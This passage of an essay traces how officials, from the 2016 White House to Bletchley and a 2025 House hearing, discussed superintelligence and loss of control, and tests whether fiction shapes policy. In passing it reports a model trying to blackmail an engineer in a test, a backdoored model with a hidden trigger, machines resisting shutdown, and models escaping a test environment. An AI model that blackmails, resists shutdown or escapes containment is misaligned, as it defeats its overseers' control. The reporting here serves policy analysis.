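Bostrom's institute had proposed four topics to the White House, including how to keep an algorithm from resisting human interference. If Bostrom is right that capable machines would resist being switched off, pulling the plug could fail when it is needed. Obama may not have meant his joke about pulling the plug as a plan, but he saw some prudence in watching for benchmarks. MIRI quotes him as expecting "our kids, or our grandkids" to see general AI coming and deal with it.

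Later in the interview, in a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, he used the word "singularity", saying that most people weren't worrying about it but about whether a machine would take their job. The polls of 2026 suggest that voters still rank the two roughly this way, even though many more of them now say they fear extinction.

Both sides liked the council's report. MIRI called it "very promising" because the White House had acknowledged the long-term risk and recommended research on it. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, praised the council in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017) because it "wisely ignores concerns about the Singularity". The council had in fact addressed those concerns, and Bundy went on to summarise its reasons for dismissing them. An official document that explains the idea while dismissing it still gives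 the idea's supporters something to quote, much as Sherman's clause of 2003 had done.

### Frankenstein in Strasbourg, Hollywood in London

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* opens by citing Frankenstein's monster, the myth of Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and the robots of Karel Čapek as evidence that people have long "fantasised" about building intelligent machines. A later clause acknowledges that AI "could surpass human intellectual capacity" in the long term, and the next clause turns to automated decisions by businesses and public authorities.

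The members cited the possibility that machines could surpass people, but they did not explain what would follow or ask for any action on that event in particular. They did want people to keep control over intelligent machines "at all times", and they called for research into long-term risks and opportunities. Their practical requests were about robots that were already on sale or soon would be. They asked for a register of advanced robots, a European agency to advise on them, a "black box" to record a robot's decisions, and above all rules on who pays when a robot causes damage.

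Fiction also shaped one of the legal considerations. Isaac Asimov's stories contain laws that forbid robots to harm people, and the resolution treats these laws as directed at the people who design, make and operate robots, because nobody can convert them into machine code. The members also pictured the danger as physical. They listed "at least a minor physical support" among the features of a smart robot, so their definition would arguably have excluded a superintelligent program in a data centre.

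The European Parliament adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to its summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. The resolution was a non-binding request for the European Commission to propose a law. As with the American nanotechnology act, a large majority for a long text is poor evidence that members cared about one clause in it.

Fourteen months later, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was much less receptive to the idea. The summary of its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), mentions superintelligent machines only to set them aside. The committee found many of the hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality" and judged the real opportunities and risks "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

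The committee had heard 57 witnesses and received 223 written submissions, but it based its statement that there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI on the written evidence of one computer scientist, Michael Wooldridge. Few specialists would have contradicted him at the time. Based on that statement, the committee used "artificial intelligence" in its report to mean only narrow systems unless it specified otherwise, so most of its recommendations could not apply to anything like a singularity.

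Much of the committee's evidence was about how films and the press portrayed AI. It said they led people to imagine AI as a humanoid robot "with or without murderous intentions". Researchers blamed Hollywood for the public's fears and worried about a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* testified that putting robots or AI in a headline was guaranteed to double the number of people who clicked on it. Other witnesses blamed scientists, who they said exaggerated AI's abilities in order to win grants. The historian David Edgerton objected to trying to win the public over at all. He wanted Parliament to give people choices instead of helping them to embrace changes "dictated from above".

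The committee thought that AI-specific laws were inappropriate at that stage. It recommended that the government convene a global summit to agree on norms for AI. Britain held such a summit five years later, but devoted it to the most powerful systems and to dangers that the committee had considered remote.

### The autumn of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and two political leaders read it out that autumn.

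The first was Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, in her yearly address to the European Parliament on 13 September. In *2023 State of the Union Address*, von der Leyen (2023) promised that AI would improve health care and productivity, but she also quoted the experts' view that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". She then called for a panel on the risks and benefits of AI, modelled on the IPCC, the international body that assesses climate science. Her other proposals had little to do with extinction. She urged Parliament to finish the AI Act, which the Commission had drafted two years before, and announced that AI start-ups could train their models on Europe's supercomputers, which would, if anything, bring superhuman AI closer.

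Six weeks later, Sunak (2023) ranked the dangers of AI in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society in London. He started with chemical and biological weapons, went on to terrorism and crime, and ended with "the most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity loses control of AI completely through what he called "super intelligence". He quoted the same sentence as von der Leyen, but he also told people not to lose sleep over this risk and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen.

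Sunak therefore agreed with the White House of 2016 that the danger was remote, but he reached a different conclusion because he gave weight to how bad it would be. The council had argued mainly from how distant and uncertain it was. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 60 million lives is, on average, as bad as certainly losing 60,000, which no government would ignore. But anyone can attach a small probability to any imagined disaster, so a government needs evidence for taking one more seriously than another. Sunak's evidence was that many of the biggest AI developers were giving the warning themselves.

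Sunak said Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to examine new models for risks from bias to the most extreme, so that companies would no longer be "marking their own homework". He had already put £100 million into a taskforce, which he said was more than any other country had spent on AI safety. He also proposed an international panel to report on the state of the science. But he would not "rush to regulate", because he doubted anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. In the same speech he listed almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and £2.5 billion for quantum computers.

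An institute that tests for bias as well as loss of control is useful whether or not superintelligence ever arrives, so Sunak was still following the council's advice to choose policies that make sense either way. But a head of government was now giving the extreme case as one of the reasons for spending the money.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government. They recognised that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic". The declaration does not use the words "singularity", "superintelligence" or "extinction".

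The signatories made modest promises. They agreed to identify risks together, develop policies based on those risks, support a network for research on the safety of the most advanced models, and meet again in 2024. They would cooperate "as appropriate" and accepted that their approaches might differ. No signatory took on a duty specific enough for another to accuse it of a breach. The declaration's main achievement was that rival governments signed the same description of the danger. None of them had ever given the singularity that much official recognition.

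### A clip from *The Matrix*

On 25 June 2025 the US House Select Committee on China held a hearing on artificial intelligence. The official announcement, *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), presented it as an inquiry into how America could outpace authoritarian governments. The organisers had not advertised it as a discussion of superintelligence. The committee's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), lists sixteen members as present, eight from each party.

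Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, opened by playing a clip that he said came from *The Matrix* and that he described as showing "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". Zvi Mowshowitz, who watched the recording for *Congress Asks Better Questions*, complains that the clip was from something else. In 2003 committee members had mentioned Crichton's novel mostly as an example of what serious people need not discuss. Krishnamoorthi used the film to introduce the AGI Safety Act he was working on, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. Mowshowitz agrees with the aim but points out that nobody knows how to ensure either thing. Strict enforcement of such a bill would therefore amount to a ban, while the bill would do very little if officials accepted a company's assurance that it had complied.

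The best-known testimony came from Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. In the written version, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, Beall said America was in two races with China. The first was the familiar contest for commercial, military and political advantage, which he said America could win. The second was a race towards artificial superintelligence, in which "humanity" competed "against time and our own creation", and which "cannot be won – only survived". He suggested a narrow dialogue with Beijing on superintelligence and perhaps a treaty, if the two sides could find a way to verify it.

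The distinction is useful, but the two races are hard to separate. Beall wanted America to dominate the first through "deregulation and acceleration". The same laboratories, chips and engineers that produce commercial AI would also produce superintelligence, so a country that speeds up in the first race probably speeds up in the second. At least one member, Ritchie Torres, a Democrat from New York, treated the two as a single race. He expected the first country to reach superintelligence to become the superpower that sets the rules for everyone else.

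Other members asked about losing control. Transformer's newsletter report on the hearing, *Washington is waking up to AGI*, quotes Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, who took from Beall's testimony that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". She asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of a system that the whole world would then have to contend with. According to Mowshowitz, she ran out of time before anyone could answer. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, said that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development. This is the central step of Good's argument, though Moran did not mention Good or the singularity. Seth Moulton, a Democrat from Massachusetts, proposed an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit what adversaries could do with AI "at the extremes".

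Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, asked about experiments on AI models. In one, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that their model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer in a test scenario. In another, a model behaved normally until something activated a hidden pattern of behaviour. Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, replied that testing could detect such problems. "I'm not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn told him. Dunn could ask about experimental results, whereas witnesses in 2003 could offer Sherman only forecasts. But the results came from staged situations and don't show how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use.

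Clark also thought that someone could build what he called "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027. Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, wondered whether safety work would slow America down. Clark compared safety work to airbags and seat belts, which had helped carmakers sell more cars. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, thought that too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down. Mowshowitz mostly agrees with Clark for now, because businesses want models they can trust, but he expects safety and speed to conflict more as systems become more powerful.

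The forecaster Peter Wildeford called the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI in the history of Congress. At least five of the sixteen members raised AGI, superintelligence or AI that does its own research, whereas in 2003 Sherman was nearly alone. But most of the discussion was about beating China. The No Adversarial AI Act, which the committee's two leaders introduced that week, would have stopped the federal government from using Chinese models. Krishnamoorthi was still drafting his AGI Safety Act. Congress was also considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which it soon dropped. Of the four levels, superintelligence had reached official mention at the hearing, while competition with China was on the policy agenda.

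### Why officials stopped saying "singularity"

| Date | Official statement | Terms for the danger | Kind of mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | National Science and Technology Council | Singularity, intelligence explosion | Dismissing |
| February 2017 | European Parliament | AI that surpasses human intellect | Citing |
| April 2018 | House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | Superintelligent machines | Dismissing |
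| September 2023 | von der Leyen | Extinction | Warning |
| October 2023 | Sunak | Superintelligence, loss of control, extinction | Warning and committing |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration (UK Government) | Issues of control, catastrophic harm | Warning and committing |
| June 2025 | Members of the House committee, in Transformer | AGI, superintelligence, loss of control | Warning |

The council and Obama used the word "singularity" for something the government could leave for later. Sunak and the governments at Bletchley wanted to act on the danger but never used the word. A researcher who counted only that word would conclude that officials had lost interest just as they were becoming worried.

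Officials avoid the word "singularity" partly because of what it means. Nobody can steer events after a singularity, so a minister who warned of one would be announcing a problem that ministers cannot solve. "Loss of control" describes much the same event but implies that somebody has control now and has a duty to keep it. It is also something an institute can study. Engineers can put a model in a staged situation and see whether it tries to blackmail the people in charge, as Anthropic's researchers did, but they have no test for a singularity.

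The reputation of the word "singularity" must have contributed too. By 2016 the main professional bodies were putting "technological singularity" in quotation marks, and general readers associated it with Kurzweil and immortality. Companies used "AGI" and "superintelligence" for their own goals, and officials tend to adopt the vocabulary of the people who brief them. These terms are less exact than they sound. In the week of the House hearing, Transformer mentioned reports that negotiations between Microsoft and OpenAI were stuck on the definition of AGI, a term in their contract. If two companies with so much money at stake couldn't agree on its meaning, a court would struggle to apply a law like Krishnamoorthi's.

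Diplomats had another reason to choose mild words. "Issues of control" can refer to a chatbot that ignores its instructions or to machines that seize power, so a government that worries only about the first can sign beside one that worries about the second. But readers can't tell from the text how many signatories had the larger danger in mind.

The change of vocabulary also removed the claim about speed, because "AGI" and "superintelligence" describe only levels of ability. An official who expects superintelligence to come slowly can plan for years of hearings and consultations, but an intelligence explosion would leave no time for them. Moran's question about automated research was one of the few times the claim about speed returned to the official record.

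### Better machines or better advocates

Officials may have changed their minds because AI systems improved or because people who feared superintelligence became better at persuading them, but the dates rule out the simplest version of each explanation.

If persuasion alone were enough, official statements would probably have changed earlier. By the autumn of 2016, Bostrom's book had been a bestseller for two years, Hawking and Musk had given their warnings, Obama had spoken to Musk about the subject, and Bostrom's institute and MIRI had both written to the White House. Despite their fame and access, these advocates got only a recommendation to do some research and monitor developments.

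Progress in AI alone did not change official views either. The council reported that the best system's error rate on a well-known image recognition test fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, compared with about 5 per cent for people. It admitted that this pace had surprised experts. But each system still did only one thing, and the case for dismissal in both Washington and London rested on the gap between narrow and general AI. ChatGPT and its successors weakened this argument, the strongest one for waiting, because they could discuss law, write programs and translate, and ministers could try them themselves. The first warnings from heads of government came within a year of ChatGPT's release.

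The wording of those warnings, though, suggests the influence of advocates. Neither von der Leyen nor Sunak cited a test result as a reason to fear extinction. Both quoted the same sentence, which had been kept short enough for a speech. Sunak said he took it seriously because of who had signed it.

The two explanations are compatible if AI systems changed experts' minds first. In 2016 the professional associations told the White House that superintelligence was a distraction or decades away, and the White House agreed. In 2023 hundreds of specialists compared the danger to nuclear war, and two leaders accepted the comparison. Officials who knew nothing about the technology and followed prominent experts would have made the same shift at the same time. But several hundred signatories are not a majority of the field, so advocates still influenced which experts politicians heard.

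By 2025, Congress was getting evidence and advocacy about AI from the same people. Dunn asked Anthropic's head of policy about experiments that Anthropic had run and published. Tokuda took her warning from a witness whose job was to lobby on the subject. Officials also learned from a company, OpenAI, that two of its models had escaped a test environment, and alarm in Washington followed in September 2026.

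Neither explanation accounts for the lull in between. Transformer's report compares the mood of June 2025 with that of spring 2023 and expresses hope that it will last this time, which implies that the first wave of concern had faded. AI systems hadn't got worse in those two years, and the advocates hadn't stopped campaigning. The YouGov surveys showed that American concern about extinction also fell between April 2023 and the end of 2024, so politicians may have turned to other subjects because their voters had.

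Most plausibly, better AI systems made the warnings believable, while advocates supplied the wording and influenced the timing. The dates cannot show how much each contributed, because the governments that issued the warnings had seen the same systems and heard the same experts.

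## How to tell whether a story changed a policy

People who claim that a film or novel changed a government's policy usually point out that an official saw the film or read the book, and that a decision followed. This is weak evidence, because a president who watches one film a week sees more than four hundred in eight years, and a government makes so many decisions in that time that some will resemble a film's plot by chance.

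A story *influences* a policy if officials would have decided differently, or at a different time, had they never come across the story. Nobody can observe what they would have done without it, so an investigator has to rely on tests that the surviving evidence can answer:

1. The official demonstrably met the story, at first hand or through a briefing.
2. The decision came afterwards.
3. Documents such as memos, minutes or testimony link the story to the decision.
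4. The decision would probably not have come anyway.

A story that came out after a decision cannot have caused it, but many stories that reached officials beforehand also changed nothing. Documents that mention the story are better evidence, though officials also cite popular stories to illustrate something they already meant to do. Crichton's *Prey* appears in the committee papers behind the 2003 nanotechnology Act, for example, but the committee also had expert advice to act on. To judge whether a decision would have come anyway, an investigator needs to know what specialists had already prepared and what other events were pushing officials the same way. A story might also affect only some parts of a policy, for example by bringing a law forward five years without changing its text.

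### *WarGames* and the general's answer

In the film *WarGames*, a teenage hacker breaks into a computer at the American missile command and almost sets off a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. According to MEL Magazine's oral history of the film, he put down his index cards at a White House meeting four days later and asked whether anyone had seen it. Nobody had, so he retold the plot while the defence experts suppressed smirks.

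According to the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Several agencies then exchanged memos and studies, and fifteen months after his question Reagan signed a classified directive, NSDD-145, titled the National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security (Modern War Institute at West Point).

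New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls this one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. Reagan certainly saw the film, and the directive came afterwards. There is less documentary evidence than the number of retellings suggests, because New America, MEL Magazine, The War Zone and the Modern War Institute all rely on Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*. According to Kaplan, a series of official papers connects Reagan's question to the directive. Reagan's own behaviour at the meeting connects the film to the question, and it is good evidence if Kaplan's account is accurate.

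A similar directive would probably have come sooner or later without the film, because the weakness was real and the government was coming to depend more on computers. Vessey needed only a week to answer, so somebody in the government must already have understood the weakness. But there is good reason to think that the film brought the policy forward. The forum post *Let's play Global Thermonuclear War* (2016) reports that the engineer Willis Ware, who had worried about network security for decades, contributed to the script. If so, a specialist's warning reached the president through the film after years in which specialists had failed to get a presidential directive.

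Officials also acted on only part of the plot of *WarGames*. The film is partly about a computer that comes close to starting a war by itself, whereas Reagan's question and the directive's title concern protecting computers from people. Vessey's staff could find out whether outsiders were able to get into military systems, but they had no comparable way to investigate a machine with plans of its own.

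### *The Cobra Event* and Clinton's briefing

Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997) describes a terrorist attack on American civilians with an engineered virus. *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998), a hostile article in MIT Technology Review, attributes Bill Clinton's interest in such weapons largely to his reading of the novel. It cites a *New York Times* report from August 1998 and complains that the government was about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars in an exaggerated response to fiction.

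Time quotes the terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, who wrote in 2006 that Clinton met scientists and cabinet members in April 1998 "as a result of having read" Preston's novel, and that their briefing impressed him. Critics soon pointed out that the virus in the novel was not a realistic threat, but an implausible story can still lead a president to ask a sensible question.

Clinton's contact with the novel and the order of events are therefore reasonably well established, though both depend on press reports and a scholar's later summary. The evidence that the novel led to the spending is weaker. MIT Technology Review wrote only that the policy was "apparently inspired, at least in part" by fiction, and later accounts tend to drop that qualification. Liptak's *Pathogen induced collapse*, a review of a recent book on biological war, recounts the episode as an anecdote the reviewer read years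 ago.

The spending also had other causes. The Aum Shinrikyo sect had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and in 1996 Congress passed a law to prepare American cities for attacks with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Doctors were already publishing on bioterrorism, and Preston had used contacts in the Centers for Disease Control and the FBI for his research. Clinton would probably have spent more on biodefence without reading the novel. The novel better explains why he took a personal interest and called the April meeting, where scientists made the case for acting.

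### Spaceguard and the asteroid films

The public record is most complete for asteroids, and it contradicts the popular version. Breaking Defense (2013) reports that in 1998 Hollywood released *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, then Congress held hearings on threats from space, and then NASA's budget for finding dangerous asteroids rose from $1.5 million to $3 million a year.

The hearing took place on 21 May 1998, when audiences were watching *Deep Impact* and still waiting for *Armageddon*, as The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?* reported. Cherry (1998), in a NASA memorandum on the hearing, records that the agency's witness, Carl Pilcher, told members that NASA had already doubled the budget to $3 million, so the hearing cannot have caused the increase. *Deep Impact* had been in cinemas for about two weeks, very little time for a film to change an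 agency's budget. NASA had also already adopted the goal of finding, within ten years, 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide.

The goal had a long history, most of which appears in NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, a report of 1992, and in the testimony of the planetary scientist Clark Chapman (1998), in *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*:

- In 1980 Luis Alvarez and colleagues proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, and a year later NASA held a workshop on the danger.
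- In 1989 an asteroid passed close to Earth. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics then took recommendations to a House committee, which in 1990 directed NASA to study how to find such objects faster.
- In 1992 NASA's experts delivered a plan for an international network of telescopes. Little happened.
- In 1994 the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. At Congress's request, NASA formed a second committee.
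- In 1995 that committee set out the 90 per cent goal and a budget of $24 million for the first five years, or nearly $5 million a year.

NASA's $3 million was well below what its advisers had asked for three years earlier. Chapman testified that at the 1998 rate of discovery, the search would take almost a century.

Even the date of the official mandate is uncertain. A summary reprinted in *NEO News* (2010) dates Congress's first mandate to 1998, but the astronomer David Morrison told the House subcommittee in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2002) that its parent committee had imposed it in 1995. If Morrison is right, the mandate came three years before either film. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) attributes the rise in interest mostly to the discovery in the late 1980s of a huge impact crater in Mexico, and adds that the collision on Jupiter showed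 that impacts still happen. Its explanation doesn't mention the films.

*Deep Impact* may still have helped to fill the hearing room, but so may the headlines of March 1998, which wrongly warned that a mile-wide asteroid might hit Earth in 2028. Chapman mentioned the film mainly to set its subject aside. He said that a comet that size strikes perhaps once in 100 million years and is "an appropriate topic for science fiction, but nothing to worry about". He worried instead about objects roughly a mile wide, which hit hundreds of times more often and could still end modern civilisation. The members ended the hearing by telling every witness to write a two-page action plan, and had a plan by 9 June.

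In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*, published in the 1970s, a project called Spaceguard searches the sky for dangerous objects. NASA's experts acknowledged in 1992 that they had borrowed the name for their survey. The novel passes the tests of contact, timing and documents, and on those alone it would rank above *WarGames*. But the theory that an impact killed the dinosaurs and an asteroid's near miss in 1989 gave scientists and Congress reason enough to act, so the novel probably contributed little more than the name.

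| Story and policy | Official met the story | Policy followed | Documents link them | Policy needed the story | What experts had ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* and NSDD-145 | Yes | Yes, after 15 months | Partly | Probably for its date | Long-standing warnings about networks |
| *The Cobra Event* and Clinton's biodefence measures | Yes, by later accounts | Yes | Weakly | Doubtful | Medical research and a 1996 law |
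| *Rendezvous with Rama* and Spaceguard | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the name | Only for its name | A workshop and a theory of impacts |
| *Deep Impact* and the asteroid search | Probably | No, NASA's goal came first | No | No | Detailed plans from 1992 and 1995 |

In the two presidential cases, the story led a president to ask a question, and specialists who already knew the subject well answered it. This fits Kingdon's model, in which a proposal has to exist before an issue gets attention. It may also explain why decades of fiction about intelligent machines had so little effect on policy. When Obama's staff asked in 2016 whether such a thing could really happen, most experts told them it was decades away.

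### What legislators do with a story

Historians study real decisions but can't rerun them without the story. Experimenters can estimate a story's effect by choosing at random who receives it and comparing the two groups, but they usually have to measure a much smaller outcome than a directive or a budget.

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the most relevant experiment. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 American state legislators. Each legislator received one of six messages with an invitation to a webinar on AI. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between America and China. Others offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet, and a control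 message only introduced the think tank. Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

Stories raised engagement by 30 per cent compared with the control message. This increase is relative, so if 10 in 100 legislators had responded to the control message, 13 in 100 would have responded to a story. Expert information raised engagement just as much, so the experiment is no evidence that stories work better than facts. It shows that legislators respond more to either one than to a message introducing an organisation. In both parties, messages about ethical and social effects worked as well as messages about the economy and geopolitics.

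Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to respond, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to reach newcomers. But legislatures with few resources, which arguably needed the information most, responded much less than those with more staff and longer sessions.

A story's effect may also depend on whose story it is. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes trials of emails about substance use. When the sender told someone else's story, engagement did not improve and sometimes fell, perhaps because the story seemed inauthentic. The think tank's message about Williams also told someone else's story, yet it worked. The two teams studied different subjects and made different comparisons, so neither result gives a general rule.

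A click shows that someone, possibly an assistant, briefly noticed a message. It doesn't show that the legislator agreed, remembered the story a month later or voted differently. Legislators may open more emails of one kind without being any more likely to read the briefing inside or ask for advice. A click ranks below an official mention on the scale from public attention to binding decision.

Field experiments can measure effects closer to a policy decision. Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center that, while working for a caucus in a southern state legislature, he briefed about 75 legislators on real bills, chose at random who received which information, and then looked at the positions they took. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) used such experiments to measure how briefings affected legislators' positions. Researchers could test stories about AI in the same way, by giving some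 legislators a scenario and others a technical summary before they decide whether to support a bill. Schiff and Schiff tested narratives about events that had already happened, so we can't infer from their results how legislators would respond to fiction about superintelligence.

### Killer robots and the public

A film can also reach officials through their voters. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare people. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested that accusation on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and summarised the results on Good Authority, a political science website.

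Young and Carpenter asked respondents which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that science fiction would be on their minds, and half answered afterwards. The researchers also varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". Neither the phrase nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the most devoted viewers were even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first.

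The link between viewing and opposition doesn't prove that the films caused the opposition, since people who already distrust machines may enjoy such films more. The survey randomized only the order and wording of its questions. The finding about devoted viewers is more suggestive, but it concerns a small part of the sample. A larger problem is that nearly every American adult has grown up with these films, so nobody can assemble a comparison group that has never heard of killer robots. Researchers can still test the effect of a reminder by asking about *The Terminator* just before a survey question.

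When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction and most gave moral or tactical reasons. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had also found that the label did not affect public support for a ban, though it did seem to affect media coverage. If so, a fictional image could affect policy by getting a campaign into the newspapers without changing anyone's opinion of the weapons.

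Other features of a question do change the answers. A researcher who had run his own surveys reported in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that support for autonomous weapons rises when the question presents them as more necessary. Fiction may also change what people are willing to do more than what they fear. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) found in three experiments that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. The experiments did not support the common belief that such stories reduce trust in politics.

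These surveys measure what people answer within minutes of reading something. To affect policy, an answer has to last, matter enough to influence a vote or prompt a letter, and reach someone in office. The polls on extinction suggest that the second condition is the hardest to meet, since most voters who expect AI to end humanity don't name AI as a top issue.

### Recent experiments on AI risk

It seems hard to change specialists' minds with a short text. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI or machine learning and randomly gave each of them one of four readings. Three were the AI researcher Stuart Russell's case for worrying about AI's goals, Bill Joy's *Wired* article, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, for comparison, was a news article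 on AI that didn't mention existential risk. Participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading.

Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large effect. About one in ten of the people invited took part, and many of the safety researchers came from a fellowship that Field belonged to. The result is weak evidence that stories don't persuade experts, but it does rule out a dramatic change in their views.

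Audiences who choose to attend a talk are easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a March 2026 Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, the book's co-author, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

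Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent. This overstates the change because participants chose among seven ranges, so a few people moving up one range can shift the median by a whole range. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. Newcomers changed their answers most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, 2 lowered their estimates and none raised them.

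The event had no comparison group, so the survey can't separate the effect of the book's story from the effect of Soares's presence, Kestin's questions or an hour spent thinking about extinction. Some participants may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the survey was anonymous. Even before the talk, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which left little room for a change that might matter to policy.

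*The As-If Machine* (2026) has a better design for separating these effects, although its subject is science funding. Its first experiment randomly assigned 1,007 American adults to three groups. The first group spent about six minutes working with an AI system to write a story in which they themselves waited 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. The second read a ready-made story about a girl whose cancer had been cured. The third also wrote with the AI system, but about a harmless subject such as meeting a celebrity. Comparing the first and third groups separates the effect of the policy story's content from the effect of the novelty of writing with a machine.

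The researchers measured how close the problem felt separately from what people thought of the policy, and they report that personalised stories can make distant risks feel close. Keeping the two measures separate is sensible because a person may feel a danger more vividly and still oppose spending money on it. An equivalent study of AI risk would ask people to write about losing control of a machine, then measure whether they support a particular law and what they would give up for it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's larger experiments concern existential risk from AI, but they mainly test whether warnings about that risk distract people from present harms.

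### When a warning sounds like a film

A story can also make officials and experts less willing to listen. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) list four reasons why technical researchers had written so little about existential risk from AI. One is that the idea first became popular as a science fiction trope and recent media reports had relied heavily on sensational fictional images, which deterred some academics. The others are the size of the problem, a research culture that seldom discussed harmful effects, and the ease of explaining the same work by more ordinary applications. Critch and Krueger did not measure how much each reason contributed, so the list is the informed opinion of two people who worked in the field.

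If they are right, the harm to policy is indirect but serious. Reagan and Clinton could turn to specialists who had already studied the problem. When academics avoid a subject because it sounds like a film, an official who later asks about it finds fewer people who can answer and fewer proposals to adopt.

Some of the comments Field collected fit this account. One participant dismissed a reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another compared its forecasts with Kurzweil's books. A third said the top misconception about AI risk is that machines will become conscious and try to eliminate people "like many movies". Field suggests that cartoonish versions of the danger are better known than the technical arguments, even among experts. Almost two-thirds of his participants knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea behind Bostrom's warning that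 machines may resist being switched off. But some of these critics also had substantive objections. The one who mentioned Kurzweil was criticizing the habit of extending a trend line, an objection that would apply equally to a forecast without a story.

Politicians have met the same problem with other dangers. SpaceDaily reported that at a 2002 hearing on asteroids, Anthony Weiner, a Democrat from New York, complained that "for too long we've assumed that the worst asteroid risk would come from Hollywood". The association with films had not stopped the search for asteroids, which was more than half complete by then. Astronomers could answer sceptics by pointing to craters, a collision on Jupiter and a growing catalogue of objects. Until recently, people who warned about superintelligence had little comparable evidence.

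This kind of influence is hard to find in archives, because an official who drops a proposal for sounding like *The Terminator* has little reason to record why. The documented cases are therefore mostly ones in which a story seemed to help its cause, which may make fiction look more helpful than it is. Young and Carpenter's survey is a partial test of whether fiction can also hurt a cause. If the phrase "killer robots" made the danger seem silly, it should have reduced opposition to the weapons, but it didn't. However, they surveyed the general public, while Critch and Krueger were writing about academics, who may risk more professionally by seeming to take a film seriously.

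## Who carries technical warnings to officials

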